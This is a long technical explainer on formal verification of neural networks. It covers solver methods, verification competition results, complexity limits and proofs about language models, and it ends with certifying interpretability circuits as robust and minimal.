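The conditions force h to equal z when d = 1 and to equal zero when d = 0. A solver typically starts by allowing d to take any value between 0 and 1. In the small network, the last two conditions are then h ≤ 2·d and h ≤ z + 2 − 2·d. Adding them and halving the result gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, the same line that CROWN uses, so the solver also starts from a bound of 3. It then applies branch and bound to the signs by fixing d to 0 or 1 for one unit after another.

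These solver methods are sound and complete for ReLU networks if the arithmetic is exact, but practical implementations round their results. The methods become slow as networks grow, so developers often combine them with bounds that are faster to compute. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, after computing tight values of l and u with its own method.

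A tool with no support for hidden layers can still prove an internal limit. The user cuts the network off after the hidden layer and adds one unit that computes h1 + h2. The sum is now the output of a smaller network, and any verifier can bound it. If the claim relates a hidden value to the final output, an extra connection can carry the hidden value past the remaining layers. One competition benchmark did something similar with inputs, adding a connection that copied them to the output because the old specification language could not relate the two. Because the verifier checks an altered file, someone has to make sure that the alteration preserved the network's original computation. An early hidden layer is often easier to bound than the output, since the relaxation loosens over fewer layers.

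### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing. The organisers group related questions into benchmarks and scale the totals on each one proportionally so that the best tool gets 100. A tool's overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores, so a benchmark with 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080.

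The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 in an extended track. The 2026 competition had 24 in the regular track and 6 in the extended track. The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives regular-track results for the tools that entered in both years and for Vibecheck, the best newcomer. The shares are based on 2,699 questions in 2025 and 3,373 in 2026.

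| Tool | Score 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Questions settled 2025 | Score 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Questions settled 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 95% | 2,344.0 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 78% | 1,813.6 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 90% | 1,725.5 | 78% |
| NNV | 796.4 | 41% | 1,149.5 | 59% |
| CORA | 987.2 | 69% | 1,055.5 | 53% |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 59% | 489.3 | 41% |
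| SobolBox | 593.3 | 53% | 450.8 | 17% |

In both years the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors. Vibecheck uses most of the methods above, including zonotopes, adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and no wrong answers from it were detected in the competition.

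The overall shares overstate how close the problem is to being solved. Nearly a third of the 2026 questions come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 units, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91 percent. It settled every question on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, but only 80 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and 62 percent on two small vision transformers. On a benchmark of traffic-sign networks, it found counterexamples to 36 of 45 claims, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Some benchmarks are difficult by design. In one new set, at least half of the questions were ones that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in advance or had taken over 100 seconds on, and it settled 63 percent of that set.

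A question counted as settled may also have been answered incorrectly. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. The benchmark's designers had already removed the questions with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have found better bounds, but the competition provides little evidence of whether it did. SobolBox isn't designed to be sound. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a limit as proved if all the outputs it has found are within the limit. In 2025 the organisers found that it gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers.

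All the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe concern outputs. They show how well the methods work on various kinds of networks, but they don't directly measure performance on internal limits.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the family of 45 collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied. Each network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases) and takes five inputs that describe an encounter between two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

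One of the ten properties Katz and colleagues wrote down concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. It applies when the distance is at least about 55,948 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's is at most 60. The score for "clear of conflict", the advisory that calls for no manoeuvre, must then be at most 1,500, whatever the angles between the two aircraft. Like h1 + h2 ≤ 2.5, this property puts an upper bound on one quantity over a box of inputs.

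Several tools proved this property for all 45 networks in the 2026 competition, and PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes CROWN bounds with adjustable slopes but never splits, proved it for none of them. As in the small network, the relaxation alone was too loose, and splitting tightened the bounds enough to prove the property.

The full benchmark checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186, proving 139 claims and finding counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple found 54 of the proofs and 38 of the counterexamples, so splitting matters much more for proving limits than for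 finding counterexamples. The networks have only five inputs, which helps because a verifier can split the box of inputs instead of working through the signs of 300 units.

A new benchmark in 2026 contained 50 queries about whether outputs of ACAS Xu networks change monotonically. The answer to every query was no, and four tools found all 50 counterexamples.

Each of these proofs covers a single advisory, so none shows that two aircraft will not collide. An advisory changes the aircraft's path, and the new positions become the network's next input. Closed-loop verification analyzes the network and the physical system together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) presents the results of a separate competition on this problem, with neural networks as the controllers. A common approach starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's outputs over that set, and uses the equations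 of motion to bound the states that can follow. Those bounds define the starting set for the next step, so any looseness in them carries over and can grow.

Another approach checks only one step ahead instead of following the system through time. Developers train an additional network, called a safety certificate, that marks out a region of safe states. The verifier then has to prove that the region contains no forbidden state and that the controller never takes the system out of it. If both hold, a system that starts inside the region stays safe indefinitely. One VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, contains 12 such problems for control tasks with two to six state variables, each covering the entire range of permitted states. In 2026 three tools settled all 12, proving six certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six.

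## How size limits what can be proved

Verifiers can now check the aircraft networks quickly, but those networks have only 300 ReLUs and five inputs. On larger networks, an exact answer may require checking too many cases, and the relaxations that avoid splitting the problem into cases often become too loose to prove anything.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short hint that makes the answer quick to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

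Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether any input in the domain makes a ReLU network violate its specification is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

The proof first has to show that a violation always has a short hint. Sälzer and Lange use a list of which ReLUs are active. Given that list, the network is linear, so standard methods for linear inequalities can quickly find an input that matches the list and breaks the specification, or show that there is none. They don't use the counterexample itself as the hint because inputs are real numbers, and the original argument did not rule out counterexamples with too many digits to write down.

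The rest of the proof turns a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "A, or B, or not C". The task is to make every clause true at once. In the network each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. The clause above becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

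which is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if all of them hold.

Inputs can also be fractions, which would let the network cheat. Each input therefore also goes through

ReLU(1/2 − A) + ReLU(A − 1/2) − 1/2

The specification requires this to be zero, which for A between 0 and 1 happens only when A is exactly 0 or 1. (The corresponding part of the original proof allowed every fraction.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

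The result holds even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove it for networks with a single hidden layer, and Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove it for networks only four units wide. Limits on internal operations are no easier to verify in general, because a hidden layer is the output of the smaller network that ends at that layer.

The number of cases to check depends on the number of undecided units, whose total z is positive for some inputs in the domain and negative for others. Each one can double the number of cases, so n undecided units can produce up to 2^n cases. Twenty units can produce about a million cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10^90. Checking that many at a billion cases per second would take more than 10^73 years.

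### Why real networks are often easier

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and networks are not normally trained to encode 3SAT problems. In practice many units are decided, especially when the domain is small. Both units of the small network are undecided on the full square, but restricting x1 to between 0.5 and 1 and x2 to between −0.5 and 0.5 leaves only one case. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, and the same argument works when the bound is on the number of undecided units.

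Having few inputs also helps. In a single layer of 300 units with five inputs, each unit divides the input space with a flat cut. The 300 cuts make at most about 20 billion pieces, each with one pattern, so nearly all of the 10^90 conceivable patterns are impossible. The aircraft networks spread their units over several layers, so this count doesn't apply to them, but they benefit in a similar way.

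The difficulty of a proof also depends on how tight the limit is. A loose limit, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 4, can be proved without splitting, and branch and bound works well when most cases have this kind of slack.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Relaxations avoid the explosion of cases, but they can lose precision at every layer. Suppose a layer outputs the sum and the difference of two numbers, with biases large enough to keep both ReLUs active. Two such layers double the original numbers and add a constant to each. If each number starts with a range of width 2, its true range after two layers has width 4, but interval propagation gives 8. After 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds are exact in this example because no unit is undecided, but each undecided unit can make them looser.

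Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) investigated whether better algorithms could fix this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that a large family of fast verifiers all work on versions of the same relaxed problem, in which each ReLU can take any value in the triangle between its graph and the upper straight line. This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph (a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points), so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU as a function of z can be tighter.

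Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds this relaxed problem allows, for networks that classify small images. These bounds closed little of the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. They concluded that the whole family of methods faces the same barrier.

The small network has the same problem. This relaxation cannot give a tighter bound on h1 + h2 than the earlier bound of 3, so it cannot prove the limit of 2.5, even with more computation.

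*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier by relaxing each ReLU together with the separate inputs that make up its total. In the small network x1 is at most 1, which gives

h1 ≤ 1 + x2

h2 ≤ 1 − x2

The sum is at most 2, the exact maximum. A ReLU with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, so the verifier has to search for useful ones. The cuts and splits in α,β-CROWN also get past the barrier. All these methods need more computation to gain the extra precision, and according to the paper, finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original problem.

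### Why the number of parameters misleads

The benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues list for the 2025 competition vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
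| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values |

VGGNet16 has by far the most parameters, but some of its questions let only one pixel vary. A pixel has three colour values, so the domain has at most three dimensions and a verifier can cut it into small pieces. Questions about the same network that let all 150,528 input values vary are much harder.

The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters. Their designers kept them to two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation to make verification feasible. Even so, in 2026 α,β-CROWN neither proved nor disproved more than a third of the properties it was tested on for these models, partly because the designers had removed those that a basic verifier could easily prove.

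The size of the domain, the number of undecided units and the kind of operation are therefore better guides to what can be proved than the parameter count. All three make language models hard to verify. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens.

### Attention and normalisation

Attention computes a score s for each of K tokens and turns the scores into shares with the softmax function:

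share of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

Each share depends on all the scores. If there are two tokens with scores between −1 and 1, each share can range from 0.12 to 0.88. Giving each share its own interval would allow both to be 0.88 at once, although they always add up to 1.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute the exact worst case when each attention score can vary within its own interval. Suppose the verifier needs the lowest possible average of the tokens' values, weighted by their attention shares. The average is lowest when the tokens with the lowest values get their highest possible scores and the others get their lowest. The verifier can therefore sort the K tokens by value and try only K + 1 combinations of scores instead of 2^K. For a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of images with a proof from 20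 to 78 percent. For a network that distinguishes all ten digits, the share was only about 1 percent when the same amount of change to the image was allowed.

More tokens make the problem worse. In tests on artificial data, the method found proofs in 18 percent of cases with 4 tokens, 5 percent with 8, 0.7 percent with 16, and none with 32 or more. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that separate score intervals cannot give a tighter bound, so any improvement has to use information the intervals leave out, such as how the scores depend on one another.

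The scores are built from products of activations. If both factors are the same x between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting on the sign of x would make a ReLU linear in each case, but it doesn't make the product linear.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. It turns 0.6 and 0.4 into almost exactly 1 and −1. Swapping the two activations changes each by 0.2 but changes each result by 2. This magnification grows as the standard deviation shrinks, so a verifier that can't rule out a very small standard deviation gets very loose bounds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits how loose they get by using the fact that no normalised value in a list of d activations can exceed √(d − 1). In the smallest version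 of GPT-2, d is 768, so the limit is about 28.

### Proofs about language models so far

*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (2026), a review of 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, lists language models as a topic for future work. Researchers have since published several results, which concern either a large model on a very small domain or a tiny model on a broad one.

Zhang and colleagues worked with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. They let each number change by up to 0.002 and tried to prove that the most likely next token stays the same. They proved this for 20 of 50 inputs, and for 45 when they compared that token only with the others in the top 20. This change is at most about 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the range they tested includes no text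 except the original.

These results are also not strict proofs, because they depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and then doubled as a safety margin. A search for counterexamples found none, but the true error could still be larger than the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues' results on attention in GPT-2's first layer don't have this gap, and they are proofs about the inside of a real language model. One attention head is known for attending to repeated words. On all 60 test sentences with a repeated name, they proved that the head's most-attended token stays the same when the embedding numbers change by up to 0.0005. For another head reported to have the same role, they could prove this for only one sentence.

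Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyzed models up to Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, but only one layer at a time. They bounded the difference between part of a model and a simpler network that interpretability researchers study in its place. Each proof covers a region around the activations the model produces when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Ideally, they would start from the text and carry the bounds through all the earlier layers, but they write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The proofs therefore don't show that every rewording stays inside the region.

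Proofs about much smaller transformers can cover far broader domains. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) disabled parts of small transformers and proved that one skill was gone while another remained. Their exact proofs cover every token sequence and a range of embeddings around each token. However, the exact solver could not handle softmax or layer normalisation, so they had to use relaxations for a standard transformer. The skills also had exact definitions, which many harmful abilities lack.

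Researchers can also prove something about a large model without bounding any activations, if the proof covers only one prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a response satisfies a given rule. A program repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished response, and a separate checker accepts or rejects each finished one. If the accepted responses add up to 30 percent probability and the rejected ones to 50 percent, the chance of an acceptable response must be between 30 and 50 percent.

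They applied this to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and needed about two minutes per prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B, they used 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. They proved that the chance of a toxic response was above 10 percent for 279 prompts and at most 10 percent for one, and could not resolve the other 20. These proofs cover only responses of up to 32 tokens, and a response counts as toxic if an automatic classifier labels it toxic. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves only lower bounds on the probability of harm, which can show that a prompt is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

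None of these results establishes a limit on a pretrained language model's activations for all prompts of even ten tokens.

### Rice's theorem and the NIST proof

Some researchers argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle. They usually start from Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to alignment, assuming an infinite set of possible inputs and an AI system that can carry out any computation.

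Those assumptions don't hold for one pass through a fixed ReLU network. The pass always ends after the same number of steps, and a verifier can decide any specification made of linear inequalities by checking each of the finitely many sign patterns. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every program, so it doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, such as Turing's proof about one that computes factorials.

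Running a network repeatedly can make it harder to verify. Bournez and colleagues feed the output of a network four units wide back in as its next input and ask whether the output ever reaches a forbidden region. With a modest limit on the number of steps, this problem is NP-complete. If the limit can be exponentially large, provably no fast algorithm can solve it. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case.

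One fixed network of this kind can simulate every possible program, so fixed weights alone don't avoid Rice's theorem. Limiting the number of steps avoids it. Finite precision does too, because the construction stores unlimited memory in the digits of a single number, and a 32-bit number can't hold that much. Rice's theorem is more relevant to claims about everything an AI agent will ever do if it can run indefinitely with unlimited external storage.

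*The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which some true statements cannot be proved within a given system of rules. But for a fixed model with a finite context, any true limit on its activations can be proved in principle by running every input. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so that proof would take about 10^4814 runs.

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) treats a guardrail as a program that checks proofs. The argument uses statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits", where the prompt is one that a policy forbids. Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden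 prompts.

Suppose the checker could confirm such a statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a proof that the checker accepts, and output the corresponding prompt. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n this program is shorter than n bits. But it outputs the prompt, which contradicts the statement. So the checker cannot confirm any such statement once n is large enough.

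This shows that the checker can't prove how hard a prompt is to generate, which is separate from whether a guardrail blocks it. Vassilev's theorem would hold even for a guardrail that blocked every prompt, though no attack could get past it. A second version of the theorem covers models with a limited context and uses the same statement about program length. Neither version involves a network's weights or activations, so neither rules out a proof that a particular activation stays below 0.1 on a stated domain. NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating guardrails and preparing to recover quickly, which is sensible even without the theorem because attackers keep finding prompts that work.

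## Proving claims about circuits

Interpretability researchers often conclude that one part of a network does a particular job, such as recognising a digit or copying a name. To turn such a conclusion into a theorem, they have to specify which units belong to the part, what output counts as doing the job, which inputs the claim covers, and what the rest of the network does.

### Rules about active units

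The easiest claims leave the rest of the network running as usual. Prophecy, the tool from NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University that finds rules in recorded activations, works this way. One such rule for the small network is

if h1 is active and h2 is inactive, then y > 0

It holds for every input, because y is then h1 − 0 and h1 is positive.

In a larger network, someone first has to find a pattern worth proving. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) ran a network on many examples, recording which units of a layer were active and whether each output had the desired property. They then trained a decision tree to predict the property through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain unit is active. Each path through the tree that led only to examples with the property gave a candidate rule, which they then tried to prove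 with a verifier.

A proved rule can split a hard proof into two parts. To show that every input in a region A gives an output with property B, it is enough to show that every input in A produces the pattern and that the pattern guarantees B. In the small network, suppose x1 is between −0.5 and 0.5 and x2 is between 0.6 and 1. Then x1 + x2 is at least 0.1 and x1 − x2 is at most −0.1, so h1 is active, h2 is inactive, and the rule gives y > 0.

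Gopinath and colleagues did the same for one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, to prove that it advises "clear of conflict" for a certain range of distant intruders. Proving this directly took Reluplex about 31 minutes. With a pattern in the fifth of the six hidden layers, the two halves of the proof took 2 and 5 minutes. But the pattern from the tree was too weak to guarantee the advisory, and they had to extend it until it fixed the state of 48 of the layer's 50 units. Such a rule is useful as a step in a proof but explains little, because it is almost a complete list of which units in the layer are on.

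In later work with Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues proved a rule for the handwritten digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2, the verifier ruled out only six of the nine other digits in 20 minutes. When a proof fails, the tool narrows the rule and tries again. If proofs keep failing, the rule eventually covers only a single recorded image, and the proof then always succeeds. Users therefore have to check how much a proved rule covers. The researchers also extracted rules from CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, but they tested these rules without proving them. One rule for predicting when CLIP would classify a picture correctly had no exceptions in the training examples, but it was right for only 67 percent of the new pictures it applied to.

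Even a proved rule doesn't show that the units it mentions cause the network's output. A unit with no outgoing connections could appear in a valid rule if it happened to be active on the right inputs. To show that part of the network is enough to produce that output, one has to remove the rest.

### Input-robust and patching-robust circuits

Hadad and colleagues do this by patching. Let N(x) be the output of the whole network, and let C(x | α) be the output when only the circuit C computes normally and the units outside it have the fixed values α. The circuit is input-robust if

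for every x in D: |C(x | α) − N(x)| ≤ δ

The domain D consists of small regions around a few chosen inputs, and δ is a tolerance that the user sets.

In the small network, the circuit is again h1, with h2 patched to zero. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5, the circuit matches the network exactly because h2 is already zero. If each input can vary by 0.1, h2 can reach 0.2, at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, where the circuit is wrong by 0.2. The circuit is therefore input-robust if the tolerance allows an output error of up to 0.2, but not if it allows only 0.1.

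Patching with zeros has the drawback that some units are never zero in normal use, so the test puts the network in a state it would never enter. Patching with average values can do the same. Hadad and colleagues therefore also define a patching-robust circuit, which has to work with any values that the rest of the network produces somewhere in D:

for every z in D: |C(x | α(z)) − N(x)| ≤ δ

The circuit's input x stays fixed at one of the chosen inputs, and α(z) stands for the activations that another input z produces outside the circuit.

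Over a small region, a circuit can be patching-robust just because the other units hardly vary there. At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0, both hidden units equal 0.8 and the output is 0. Patching h2 to zero would change the output to 0.8. But inputs within 0.1 of this point only produce values of h2 between 0.6 and 1, so the patched output stays between −0.2 and 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.2, h1 alone therefore counts as patching-robust, even though h2 cancels h1's entire contribution.

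### Stacking the network with its circuit

To check input-robustness, Hadad and colleagues pair the network with a copy in which the units outside the circuit have fixed values, much as for claims that compare two runs. Both networks receive the same input, and the verifier must prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ on D.

For patching-robustness, the full network receives the input z, which varies over D, and the copy receives the fixed input x. Extra connections carry the activations of the units outside the circuit from the full network into the copy. A version with three branches checks both kinds of robustness at once. Each of these constructions can be verified as a single larger network, and Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for all of them.

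The choice of bounds matters more here than for a single network. In the region around x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5, h1 ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. Interval bounds treat the two copies of h1 as unrelated, so the copies can differ by 0.4, which raises the bound on the circuit's error to 0.6. Linear bounds express both copies as x1 + x2, so the copies cancel and the bound equals the true maximum error of 0.2.

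### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole network trivially agrees with itself, so a robust circuit is only interesting if it is small. The paper's main search method is a greedy algorithm that starts with the whole network and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. For each component, the verifier checks whether the circuit would still be robust without it. If so, the algorithm removes the component permanently; otherwise, the component stays. One pass takes one query per component, and the final circuit is robust because the verifier proved that each removal preserved robustness.

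The final circuit may still be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. It has six components:

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2

v6 = 0

The XOR of several values is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the XOR of all six components. This always equals x2, because v2 and v3 cancel, and so do v4 and v5. Removing a component means setting it to zero, and a circuit is faithful if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs. A faithful circuit can be minimal in four senses, from weakest to strongest:

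| Kind | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the whole network has fewer components | v1 |

All six components together are only quasi-minimal, because removing v1 changes the output but removing v6 does not. The paper's own example of an only quasi-minimal circuit is the first five components, but those are also locally minimal. Removing any single component from v1, v2 and v3 breaks the circuit, but removing both v2 and v3 leaves v1, which works. The pair v2 and v4 computes x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2), which is x2, and neither component is enough alone. This pair is still twice the size of the smallest circuit.

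On this network, the greedy algorithm removes v6 and then tries to remove v5, but without v5 the output would be x1, so v5 stays. Removing any of the other four components also changes the output. The algorithm therefore stops with five components, although v1 alone would be enough.

The circuit v1 and the circuit made of v2 and v4 share no components, and each computes the network's output. A proof that a circuit is sufficient for a task therefore doesn't show that no other part of the network can do it.

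### Monotonicity

The algorithm got stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. For example, v1 alone is faithful, but v1 and v2 together are not. A test is monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful. With a monotonic test, the greedy algorithm always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose a smaller circuit inside the final one were faithful, and pick a component that only the larger one has. When the algorithm tried to remove that component, the remaining circuit still contained the smaller one, so it would have passed the test and the algorithm would have removed the component.

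Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic under three conditions. The test must require both kinds of robustness, and the region for patching must contain the region for inputs. Finally, whenever one input produces certain values in one part of the network and another input produces certain values in a different part, a single input must produce both. The small network violates this last condition on the square. h1 reaches 2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and h2 reaches 2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, but no input produces both values because h1 + h2 never exceeds 2. Units in most networks also depend on shared inputs, so the condition will often fail. When it does, a circuit can still be proved robust, but it is no longer guaranteed to contain nothing superfluous.

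A monotonic test can also help find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding all the blocking sets would take too long, but even some of them give a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. On a network for handwritten digits, the greedy circuits sometimes matched this bound, so if the test was monotonic, they were as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues considered only blocking sets of up to three components, and each image still took thousands of queries.

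### Sampled and proved circuits compared

The main experiment compared two versions of the greedy algorithm on four image networks. One version checks each removal by running the circuit on three sample images, and the other by proving that the circuit stays within the tolerance over a small region around each image. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or help steer a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway (TaxiNet). The components are single units for MNIST and filters for the rest, where a filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places. Hadad and colleagues then used the verifier to check how many of the circuits from the sampling version were robust over the same regions. Sizes and times are averages per circuit.

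| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Robust, sampled | Robust, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

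The 100 percent result for the proved circuits is expected, because they are robust by construction. The more informative findings are that most of the sampled circuits failed and that a few extra components were enough to prevent this. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found by patching with zeros or averages passed the verifier's check for patching-robustness, depending on the network and the method.

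However, three images are a weak test. An ordinary search for counterexamples within each region might have caught many of the bad circuits far faster than a proof, although it could not have guaranteed that the remaining ones were good. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement could have come from better testing alone.

The results also depend on the size of the region. The MNIST figures are for a region in which each pixel can vary by 0.01. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 units. On TaxiNet, doubling the variation from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average circuit size to 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit that large is practically the whole network, so the proof no longer singles out any part of it.

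The tolerance also matters. For MNIST it was 2.0 and applied only to the correct digit's score, so a circuit could pass even if it gave a different digit the highest score. Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the correct digit to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up. Under that requirement, sampled circuits averaged 5.2 units and proved circuits 12.0, so the two kinds are not always similar in size. In one run of the blocking-set experiment, the requirements were so loose that a circuit with no components passed.

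All these networks are small, and the MNIST network has only about 10,500 parameters. Each circuit also concerns only three images of one class (or, for TaxiNet, three runway images), so a proof for three images of a 5 doesn't establish which units recognise fives in general.

A proof also does not show what the circuit is doing. For one photograph of a bird, the proved circuit contained a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. Hadad and colleagues looked at the filter's activations and suggested that it might stabilise the signal in the part of the picture where the perturbation was strongest. That may be right, but the verifier established only that the circuit's output stays close to the network's.

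### How hard it is to find a circuit

The greedy algorithm may not find the smallest circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) give reasons to think that no practical algorithm can do much better on every network. They ask whether a network made of ordinary layers, like the small network, contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output when everything else is set to zero.

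For a single input, this problem is already NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run of the circuit and one of the network, but 34 units allow about 17 billion possible circuits. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the search is limited to small circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation, including any that would always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest circuit.

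Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Even checking one proposed circuit requires a proof over all inputs, and the problem belongs to a class that most computer scientists believe lies beyond NP. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a set of test inputs are often unfaithful on others.

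A quasi-minimal circuit for a single input, by contrast, is easy to find. With the components in a fixed order, binary search can find a point where removing everything before it leaves the output unchanged but removing one more component changes it. For 34 components, this takes about six checks instead of the 34 that a greedy pass needs. Adolfi and colleagues point out that popular methods of automated circuit discovery, which remove one component at a time, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit has one component that is known to matter, but the others may be superfluous. Hadad and colleagues combined binary search with their robustness proofs, and this was the fastest of their methods but left larger circuits.

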